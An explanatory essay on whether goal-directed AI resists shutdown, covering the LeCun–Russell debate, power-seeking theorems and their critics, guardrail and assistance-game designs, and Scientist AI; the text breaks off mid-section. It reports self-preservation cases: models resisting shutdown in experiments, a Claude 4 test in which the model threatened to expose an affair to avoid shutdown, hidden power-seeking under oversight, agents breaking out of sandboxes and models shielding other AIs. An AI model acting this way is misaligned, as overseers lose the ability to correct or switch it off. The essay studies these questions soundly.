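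LeCun expected engineers to miss things, so he also wanted them to be able to add terms to a machine's objective after it behaved badly. He argued that societies do this to people through education and law, and that it should be easier with machines because engineers can change their objectives directly. But an update that penalized locking doors would make the coffee robot deliver slightly less reliably. Judged by the robot's present objective, that is a small loss, so it has a reason to avoid the update. Some philosophers, including Southan, Ward and Semler in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, disagree, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

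The other two replies were for cases where the safeguards had failed. LeCun pointed out that even a superintelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack, much as a virus can kill a person far more intelligent than itself. He also said that people could build a second machine solely to neutralize the first. He argued that the second machine would win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. Muehlhauser records that LeCun had floated this idea in 2016 and labeled it as not really serious. The need for similar computing power is a weak point, since a machine that has been gathering resources may have much more of it than the machine sent to stop it.

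Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan. If the robot were not omnipotent, people might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed. If it were omnipotent, it could survive in endless other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a correct but unnatural answer.

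In the coffee example, the risk of retaliation is part of c. This risk gives a weak robot a good reason to behave, but the reason weakens as the robot gets stronger. The force field, like the locked door, kills nobody but stops people from switching the robot off. Russell answered that this was one of the things he and others were trying to avoid. He called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying", which Bengio took to mean that armed protectors could be misaligned too. LeCun replied that such machines would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

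LeCun then offered Facebook, his employer, as an example of how people correct objectives. He said it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell said this proved his point. Facebook had changed course because clicks were the wrong objective, he argued, and it had given that objective to a platform that reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found this unremarkable because people had dealt with the bad side effects when they appeared.

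The Facebook case supports both men, because competent engineers did give a powerful system a bad objective but were able to replace it. However, the feed did not plan to keep its objective, whereas the coffee robot would have a reason to do so. Facebook's success is therefore weak evidence that people could correct a machine that plans ahead.

LeCun described the remaining disagreement in much the same way. He thought the two sides might differ only on the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with bad objectives that nobody could modify. He considered that risk low, because threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, arguing that people created corporations to make a profit, not to endanger humanity, and that fossil-fuel companies then outmanoeuvred everyone else.

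Bengio concluded that the dispute depended on whether people could handle misalignment. He thought it reasonable to expect that they would learn to, but he wasn't sure. He suspected that the two sides also tolerated different amounts of remaining risk. He said that as agents become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. He also worried that even if good safeguards existed, someone greedy or foolish might release a dangerous AI without them.

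### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The coffee robot example covers one goal in one situation, so a claim about almost any goal needs a more general argument. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) developed the first formal theory of this kind. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward function specifies how much reward each state gives. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Roughly, a state gives an agent more power if an optimal agent could collect more reward from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

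In their small example, the agent starts at a point with three exits. One leads to permanent shutdown, one to a room with a single state where the agent can stay, and one to a room with two such states. Suppose the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future and, for simplicity, must settle in one place. It will choose whichever of the four possible places has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among those places. Shutdown gets the highest in only 6, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on.

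In the proof, if a reward function makes shutdown the best option, swapping its rewards for shutdown and another resting place produces a function that makes staying on better. At least half of the rearrangements of any reward function therefore favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised this bound to three-quarters for the small example. It also suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best option.

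These results have several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy. For the shutdown result, it must also care about its long-run average reward.
- The environment has a particular symmetry: the options that stay open after one choice must include a copy of the options that stay open after the other.
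- "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements of the rewards, with every rearrangement counted equally.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but expect their main conclusions to generalize. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the rearrangements are not equally likely in practice. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem does show that an agent could avoid shutdown without a human-like instinct. As a forecast, it has the same weakness as the counting argument about goals, because it needs a reason to weight the possibilities equally.

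### Whether the result carries over to real machines

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks this weakness in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Engineers could then make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland to enter. A defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off. But then the number of states an option contains is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the theorem's argument about shutdown depends on that number.

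Thorstad also imagines a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make the person a robber, but that doesn't mean they came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to rearrange the values so that the person prefers a crime, but it doesn't make crime much more likely.

Both objections weaken the theorem as a prediction about trained machines. They weaken Russell's argument less, because it starts from a particular goal and doesn't rely on counting. There is no coffee to deliver in Dreamland, so the coffee robot would avoid it for the same reason it avoids shutdown.

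Another critic, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He then separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that something would be useful to have, and that it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, a machine that wants digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to take humanity apart for materials.

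Gallow proves that in a one-off choice, random desires are as likely to favour one action over another as the reverse. With more options or a series of decisions, he finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose a machine is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so the machine will wait nine times out of ten.

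This preference for later choices can conflict with survival. Gallow imagines a machine that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Under his assumptions, random desires make the machine more likely to play, because that path contains more possible choices. He also notes that a bias toward an outcome need not make it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

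*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, takes a position between Bostrom and his critics. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every possibility the alternative does and more. Real choices are seldom this simple, because they usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

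Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one will choose the first position, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that is happy with only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Neither position is more powerful for every goal, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict its choice.

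Near-absolute power is different because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty could not do better in any other position, whatever its goals. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less so about agents surrounded by strong rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and has serious drawbacks. This explains part of the disagreement between Zador, who had in mind robots that the threat of retaliation would deter, and people who worry about machines too strong to be deterred.

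Thorstad's most important point is that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The coffee robot cares only about coffee. If it also cared about people keeping control, it would have a reason not to disable the switch or lock the door, since either would take control away from them. Engineers would have to make the machine care about this, but they wouldn't have to foresee and forbid every trick it might try.

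In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the theorem to trained agents. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they treat every reward function that fits an agent's training as equally likely to be the one it learned. In unfamiliar situations, most of those functions can favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad compares this assumption to thinking that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might easily steal an albino snake because they have never seen one. The assumption is implausible because trained models do generalize from familiar cases to new ones.

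Training might still favour power-seeking for a different reason. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining power often helps a system achieve results that its trainers reward. If trainers penalize the power-seeking they notice, they may end up rewarding power-seeking that is discreet or happens where nobody is watching closely. This argument depends on how often power helps with the training tasks and how much of the resulting behaviour trainers can see, not on all goals being equally likely.

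### Experiments on resisting shutdown

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they were told that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which Thorstad calls the three most capable models, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

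This seems to resemble the coffee robot, with maths problems in place of coffee, except that the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had not told them to accept the shutdown. When the user instructed them to comply, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2 percent once they said that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

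A rival explanation is that the models had misread conflicting orders and were not protecting themselves. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this on three leading models, again by Thorstad's account. When they strengthened the shutdown request by explaining that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the reason for the shutdown, which was to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. Learning this should have made a model that wanted to survive resist more, and it would have given a model that cared only about solving problems no reason to resist less. The result fits confusion about instructions much better than it fits either motive.

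Thorstad adds that the original experiment covered a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance came from one model, Grok 4. He reads the results for the other twelve largely as evidence against widespread resistance. Grok 4's results are harder to dismiss, because it usually resisted even when directly told to allow the shutdown, and only the most emphatic wording nearly eliminated the resistance.

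Confusion about orders is also a less natural explanation for what Anthropic's Claude 4 did in a 2025 test. The model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can take a harmful step to avoid shutdown when given the opportunity, though a single staged scenario is little evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use.

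## Agents with safety written into their objective

A machine that plans toward a goal can have reasons to stop people from switching it off. Two well-known proposals keep the planning but change the objective. LeCun would give the machine fixed guardrails that every plan has to satisfy. Russell would leave it uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them correct it. In both cases, most of the difficulty is in specifying the new objective correctly.

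### LeCun's planner

In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) describes a design of the same name with several components. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions. A task cost measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, while permanently fixed guardrail costs measure danger at every step. A search procedure then looks for the action sequence with the lowest cost. Engineers already use this method, called model predictive control, to run industrial plants.

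With the guardrails as strict limits, the machine solves this problem:

choose actions a₁, …, a_T to minimize C(s₁, …, s_T)

subject to g(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t, where s_t = W(s_{t−1}, a_t)

Here W is the world model, each s is a state it predicts, and C is the task cost. The guardrail g rises above zero when a predicted state is dangerous. A machine with several guardrails has a separate limit for each.

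LeCun often says that any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, but no robot can. Suppose a robot with his design does this job with a carving knife on the table and a toddler on the kitchen floor. The task cost is the time the robot takes. One guardrail requires the blade to stay at least 50 centimetres from any person, so g is 50 minus the predicted distance.

| Route for the knife | Time | Closest predicted distance to the child | Allowed? |
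|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the kitchen | 20 seconds | 10 cm | No |
| Around the table | 30 seconds | 80 cm | Yes |
| Wait until the child leaves | 90 seconds | 200 cm | Yes |

The robot goes around the table. LeCun said in an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun* that a system with hard-wired objectives of this kind, "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". That is true of this robot, because its search rejects the direct route, no matter how much time it would save.

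LeCun's claim is not quite true of the design in the slides, where the guardrails are terms in the objective and the search minimizes the sum of those terms and the task cost. If passing too close to the child adds a penalty worth 5 seconds, the direct route totals 25 seconds, which is still less than the route around the table. A penalty of 1,000 would fix this case, but a sufficiently important task can outweigh any finite penalty. The claim therefore requires strict limits instead of penalties, but sometimes no available plan satisfies every limit. If the toddler grabs the robot's arm, the blade is already too close, and engineers must have decided beforehand what the robot does next. That decision depends on the setting, because stopping immediately is sensible in a kitchen but not on a motorway.

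### A guarantee about predictions

Even a strict guardrail applies only to the states that the world model predicts. If the model predicts that the toddler will be 80 centimetres from the blade, but the toddler runs around the table too, the blade may pass within 5 centimetres of the child without the robot doing anything its design forbids.

LeCun's slides allow for this kind of uncertainty. The world model can generate several possible futures, and the machine can plan for the average one or the worst. Planning for the worst would make the robot wait if one of those futures included a running child. But this protects people only from what the model can predict, and a robot that always allowed for the possibility of a child running by might never pick up the knife.

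The search also makes the world model's errors more dangerous than their low rate suggests. Suppose the robot considers 10,000 shortcuts that would all break the guardrail, and its world model rejects 99.9 percent of them. The model wrongly predicts that the other ten are safe. Those ten are faster than the routes that are actually safe, so the search picks one of them. A more powerful search would consider more shortcuts and find more of these errors, so improving the planner without improving the world model can make the robot more dangerous.

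Researchers have found this problem in the kind of world model LeCun favours, which he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It learns to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the exact motion of every leaf on a tree. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) explains that a planner uses such a model to predict the outcomes of action sequences unlike any in its training data, where its predictions are unreliable, and then chooses among the sequences based on those predictions. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often two standard search methods produced plans that exploited the errors of published world models. The models could not detect that these plans were bad, and restricting the size of the robot's actions removed only some of them.

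One remedy is to limit the search to familiar kinds of plans. *Skill-JEPA* adds a component that has learned what realistic action sequences look like, and the planner searches only among those. This suits a kitchen robot, but it is a more awkward restriction for a machine meant to invent new medicines, because people would value it for plans nobody has tried.

Errors build up over long plans. LeCun makes a similar argument against language models, which produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1 percent, an answer of 100 pieces would be right only 37 percent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, which is too pessimistic about current language models. LeCun's own architecture has a milder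 version of the problem. According to *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), the upper limit on a plan's losses from prediction errors grows roughly in proportion to its length, so a ten-step plan can lose about ten times as much as a single step. A robot can reduce these losses by looking again and replanning after every movement, which works well for carrying a knife but badly for actions whose harm shows up late or can't be undone.

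The guardrail must also measure the right thing. By shutting the toddler in the pantry, the robot could keep the blade metres away and still use the direct route. If the guardrail applies only while the robot is holding the knife, the robot could also satisfy it by leaving the knife on the edge of the counter. LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is less difficult than people make out, because it is similar to designing laws for people. Societies survive plenty of gaps in their laws, but judges can interpret a law in light of its purpose, and most parents would not lock a child in a pantry even if it were legal. A planner that has only the written guardrail lacks both of these safeguards.

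The best evidence for LeCun's side comes from a case where the guardrail is easy to state. A JEPA's abstract predictions do not directly show whether a robot will stay within physical limits, so in *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) trained two further models, one to turn the predictions into relative motion and one to find unsafe areas in the current camera image. They then measured the errors in past motion predictions and widened each new prediction by a matching margin. For instance, if 95 of 100 past errors were under 20 centimetres, a robot could treat every obstacle as possibly 20 centimetres nearer than predicted. A separate shield rejects any plan that might break a limit once this margin is included, and relies on having a safe backup manoeuvre ready.

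In simulated parking tests, the system succeeded in 84.4 percent of attempts with a car, 82.3 percent with a tractor-trailer and 99.0 percent in a photorealistic scene. Kim and colleagues observed no violations of the safety limits. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also adds probabilistic safety limits to a JEPA planner, so the idea is attracting engineering work. But the safety margins are reliable only while new situations resemble the ones used to measure the errors. Collision avoidance is also among the easiest safety limits to measure, and nobody has a comparable measure for whether a plan leaves people in control of their own affairs.

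### Byrnes's critique and the reply

LeCun gives his fullest account of the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The paper puts the machine's basic motives in an intrinsic cost module, a fixed component that scores how bad a state is, somewhat as pain does in an animal. A second component, the critic, learns to predict future scores. The paper suggests several possible drives, including curiosity, an attraction to human company and praise, and counterparts of pain and hunger (a low battery, for example).

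Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that nobody knows what to put in the module to make the machine care about people. A machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, and a curious one has a reason to keep exploring when people want it to stop. The sociable drives are supposed to counteract such motives. Byrnes wrote that the machine would be "torn" between its own goals and those of humans, and he saw no strong reason to expect the sociable drives to outweigh the others.

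He also doubted that the sociable drives would work as intended. Suppose people rate videos by how content the humans in them seem, and engineers train a network to reproduce the ratings and install it as one of a machine's drives. The machine might notice that films of happy people score well and start making its own. As it adjusted the films, it could discover that certain odd textures score higher than any real person. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from turning the films off, even though its interest in them seems harmless.

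The critic has the same weakness. A machine able to invent new technology would consider plans unlike anything in its training, and its search would favour plans that the critic wrongly rates as excellent. This is the problem of the 10,000 shortcuts again, but the error is now in judging what is good rather than in predicting what will happen.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a published reply to Byrnes, proposes adding an Altruism Controller to H-JEPA, the version of LeCun's design that plans at several levels, from single movements up to whole days. The controller would keep statistics on how much of a plan's appeal comes from the sociable drives and how much from the others. Saving power should usually dominate when a robot plans a hand movement, but most of the appeal of a plan for the day should come from people being happy at the end of it. If an unusually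 large share of that appeal came from power or resources, or if the situation were entirely new, the controller would interrupt and make the machine plan again.

This would help with a robot that neglects its owner to protect its battery. It would probably miss the film-maker, because the fake happiness registers with the sociable drive, so the controller would see a plan motivated almost entirely by concern for people. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* concedes that the controller could fail unexpectedly, and that there are no guarantees if the machine can tamper with its own parts. It adds that training on human feedback isn't provably safe either, which is true but doesn't support LeCun's stronger claim.

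For errors like the film-maker's, the reply makes a much larger proposal, which is to add critics that judge whether the machine's plans show sound ethics, psychology, scientific method and so on. It admits that people disagree about all of these, and that the work might need something like a Manhattan Project. A commenter answered that disagreement was not the main obstacle, because even if only one opinionated person's views counted, the commenter would still have no idea what code to write.

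LeCun could answer that strict guardrails would stop the film-maker from hurting anyone, whatever its drives were. That is a fair answer if the guardrails are good enough. But safety would then depend entirely on them, while the machine's planner constantly searched for highly rated plans that they failed to exclude.

### What LeCun has built so far

LeCun's group at Meta published the second version of its video world model, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. The researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it how actions change a scene. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects, planning from a picture of the desired result, although the researchers had collected no training data from those robots there. This is good evidence that a machine can learn a useful world model mostly by watching,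 which LeCun's proposal requires, but the researchers did not test guardrails.

He left Meta late that year and now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and had about a dozen staff and no product in early June. AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

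LeCun's main safety argument for world models is that a machine should predict the effects of its actions before it acts. In April 2026 he told an audience that almost none of today's AI agents could do this, and that this "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The argument is sound but limited, since a robot needs some ability to predict collisions in order to avoid them.

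LeCun also wants these machines to learn by experiment. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation about curiosity and other topics (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a system which is uncertain about an action's outcome should take the action and see what happens. His example is babies who throw toys from a high chair to check that everything falls. But a guardrail is least reliable when an action's outcome is uncertain. Designers could permit curiosity only where nobody can get hurt, but the machine would need to predict where that is.

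In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that future objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, he conceded that this was not simple but said engineering could solve it. Earlier that month he had dismissed the year's incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

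A sandbox is a guardrail outside the machine instead of inside its objective. If LeCun's diagnosis is right, some of the best-funded engineers in the field built bad sandboxes. That supports his view that the incidents were preventable, but fits poorly with his view that guardrails are not especially hard to design.

### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell doesn't expect anyone to write a complete list of guardrails. In the coffee robot example, the robot always had another tactic that nobody had thought to penalize. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do.

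The mathematical version is called an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what determines it. The machine therefore benefits from asking questions, watching what the person chooses and accepting corrections, because each gives it information about the payoff. If someone shouts "stop" at a robot with a fixed goal of fetching coffee, the shout tells it nothing useful for that goal, but for a robot in an assistance game, the shout is evidence that fetching the coffee was a mistake.

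Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*, which they published in 2016. The machine has thought of an action and can take it, switch itself off, or propose it and wait. If it waits, the person can either allow the action or press the off switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability q and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. The expected value of acting at once is

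10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

At q = 0.6, acting without waiting gets the machine an average of 2. Suppose the person knows for certain whether the action is good. Waiting then gets the machine +10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, for an average of 10q, or 6. The machine does better by leaving the switch alone because its objective matches the person's, so it needs no separate rule about off switches.

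People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, the machine gets +10 only when the action is good and the person allows it, and −10 when the action is bad and the person allows it anyway:

10q(1 − e) − 10(1 − q)e = 10q − 10e

When q is above 0.5, the alternative to waiting is acting, and waiting is better only while 10q − 10e is greater than 20q − 10. This simplifies to

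e < 1 − q

The right-hand side is the machine's own chance of being wrong. It defers only as long as the person is less likely to be mistaken than it is. (When q is below 0.5, the alternative is switching itself off, and waiting is worthwhile while e is below q.) With a person who errs 5 percent of the time, deference disappears as the machine grows surer:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | What it does |
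|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | Waits |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | Waits |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 | Either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |

People would sometimes want a machine to refuse to be switched off. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, for example, shouldn't let him switch it off in the fast lane. *Should Robots be Obedient?*, an early follow-up that Smitha Milli wrote with Russell and others in 2017, proved that when people are imperfect, a robot that works out what they really want can always do better than one that obeys every order, but it has to work this out correctly.

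### When the machine has finished learning

Yudkowsky calls his main objection the problem of fully updated deference. Russell's machine defers because it is uncertain, but its uncertainty shrinks as it learns. Suppose it starts with a probability of q = 0.6 that an action is good, then makes four observations, each three times as likely if the action is good. The odds that the action is good rise from 1.5:1 to about 121:1, a probability of 99.2 percent. The machine will now defer only to someone who errs less than 0.8 percent of the time. Some uncertainty may always remain, but if the machine calculates that people can give it no more information, that uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to them, and it will act on its best estimate.

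Defenders of the design reply that a machine with accurate beliefs should act in this situation. When it is 99.2 percent sure, it will be wrong eight times in a thousand, and a person who overrules it more often than that does harm. Russell adds that the machine should start with beliefs broad enough that it never rules out people's true preferences. Preferences also change, so the machine always has something new to learn.

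This reply works if the designers gave the machine a good model of human preferences. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong. Suppose the model includes tidiness, speed and safety but not privacy. The machine decides to put a camera in every bedroom, and the owner reaches for the switch. No preference the machine can represent makes the cameras bad, so it can only conclude that the owner is mistaken. More evidence will not help, because it cannot raise the probability of a preference that the model leaves out.

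Ryan Carey demonstrated this kind of failure in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for the original assistance game. Carey constructed cases in which programmers' errors in describing the possible preferences removed the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. He concluded that obedience should depend on something small enough to check, such as a single verified module, rather than on the accuracy of all the machine's beliefs about people.

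The machine can also make mistakes by misjudging how reliable people are. Suppose a person is wrong 1 percent of the time but the machine estimates 10 percent. At q = 0.95, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.4, but the machine calculates that waiting is worth only 8.5, so it acts. Milli and colleagues also found that robots do worse when they have the wrong model of what people care about or how rational they are. They suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. This is sensible, but it adds a preference for obedience that the original game was supposed to make unnecessary.

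The original game also assumes that the person sees everything the machine sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote in 2024, drops this assumption and finds that the best strategy for the pair can have the machine avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. The machine may have information that the person lacks, for instance that the smoke alarming its owner is only from burnt toast. Adding a limited communication channel between them can make the machine defer less. These results matter because the machines people most want to be able to switch off are those with much more information than they have.

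Assistance games can still be useful. For years they were too hard to solve outside tiny examples, but in 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, a method they used to train a helper in the building game Minecraft. The helper had to infer from a player's actions which of more than 10^400 possible structures the player wanted to build. It significantly reduced the number of actions that human players needed to finish a building. So a machine can be useful while uncertain about a very large space of goals. However, the helper's mistakes in Minecraft do little harm, and the experiment didn't test whether a confident helper would accept being switched off.

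### Machines that don't mind being switched off

Other researchers have tried to make a machine's response to shutdown independent of its beliefs about people. Stuart Armstrong proposed compensating the machine for being switched off. If the coffee robot gets the same value from shutdown as it expected from delivering the coffee, the risk of shutdown doesn't reduce its expected value. With delivery worth 1, leaving the switch alone is worth 1 and disabling it is worth 1 minus any value lost in the process, so even a tiny loss is enough to deter the robot from disabling it.

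In *Corrigibility* (2015), Armstrong, Soares, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found that making a robot indifferent to being switched off creates other dangers. Such a robot has no reason to repair a broken off switch, or to put one on any helper robots it builds.

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed giving a machine the final goal of being shut down. If it became powerful enough to escape its controls, its first act would be to turn itself off, which would also warn its designers. An obvious worry is that a machine that couldn't turn itself off would frighten people into doing it, if that were the quickest way to get shut down.

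The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to avoid both problems by changing the machine's preferences. It would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. Suppose a robot makes coffee in an office and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will switch it off at noon. If it took the time to disable the switch, it would make one fewer cup.

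| What the robot does | Cups if it stops at noon | Cups if it runs until evening | Chance of stopping at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| Disables the switch | 2 | 7 | 0% |

An ordinary maximizer disables the switch because it expects 7 cups if it does and 5.5 if it doesn't. Thornley's robot compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, noon with noon and evening with evening. Leaving the switch alone yields one more cup in both comparisons, so the robot leaves it alone. It ignores the fact that disabling the switch would make the longer day more likely. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proved that this kind of preference, together with some further conditions, produces an agent that ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time when it decides what to do.

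Thornley and colleagues had already trained simple agents to behave somewhat like this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to delay their shutdown. An agent's reward depended on the coins it collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and the reward shrank when the agent kept choosing the same length. The agents learned to collect coins effectively in both short and long runs, and to choose between the two lengths more or less at random.

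This aim is narrower than Russell's, which may be why it looks more achievable. Such a machine doesn't need an accurate picture of human preferences to leave its off switch alone. But it could still do serious harm before anyone pressed the switch, and its indifference extends beyond the switch. An office robot that is indifferent to how long it runs has no reason of its own to avoid falling down the stairs, so its designers would have to find some other way to make it careful.

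## Systems built to have no goals of their own

LeCun and Russell both propose machines that pursue goals, and try to make those goals safe. If intelligence brings no particular goal with it, designers might be able to go further and build a machine that understands a great deal but has no goals at all. It would have no reason to protect its off switch, because being switched off would not interfere with any goal.

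### Oracles and bounded services

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Early researchers on oracles mostly studied how to contain a superintelligence that already existed, for example by cutting it off from the internet and limiting what it could tell people. But people act on the answers they get, so an oracle with a goal, such as answering as many questions correctly as possible, could mislead its users into giving it more computers or asking easier questions.

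In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed dividing up the work instead. He expected AI to develop as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might translate documents, while others design circuits or test the designs. Together they could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. But none would need a long-term goal, so a translation service, for example, would have no reason to seek control of the power grid.

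Somebody still has to combine the services. A customer may prefer a system that decides which services to use and keeps going until the whole job is finished, and such a system is an agent. Drexler argued that these agents would be optional, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody will build them.

### Understanding without preference

Scientist AI is an attempt to build a powerful question-answerer that never acquires goals. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 to speed up scientific research, check the actions of other AI agents, and help people build smarter AI safely. That year Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

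The design starts from the three ingredients of agency in Bengio's 2025 account. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls them intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A system is goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A chess engine, for example, favours winning. A program that sorts images, trained only to give accurate probabilities, has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its engineers gave mistakes about one category double weight.

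LawZero wants a system with high intelligence, few affordances (ways to act on the world) and almost no goal-directedness. It compares this system to the laws of physics, under which an apple falls the same way no matter who is beneath it. A good enough simulation of those laws would predict a great deal without favouring any result.

Current language models are not neutral in this way. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* argues that they pick up goals in both stages of training, first by imitating people who were pursuing goals and then from human raters, who often score flattering answers above true ones. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, that some models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain by rewards and suspects that the models learned it by imitating people,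 who often protect others like themselves.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

To prevent this imitation, LawZero would rewrite the training data, a step it calls contextualization. For example, the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." Measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems would appear as facts. Nearly everything else would appear as a claim, in visibly different syntax, with its author, source and date.

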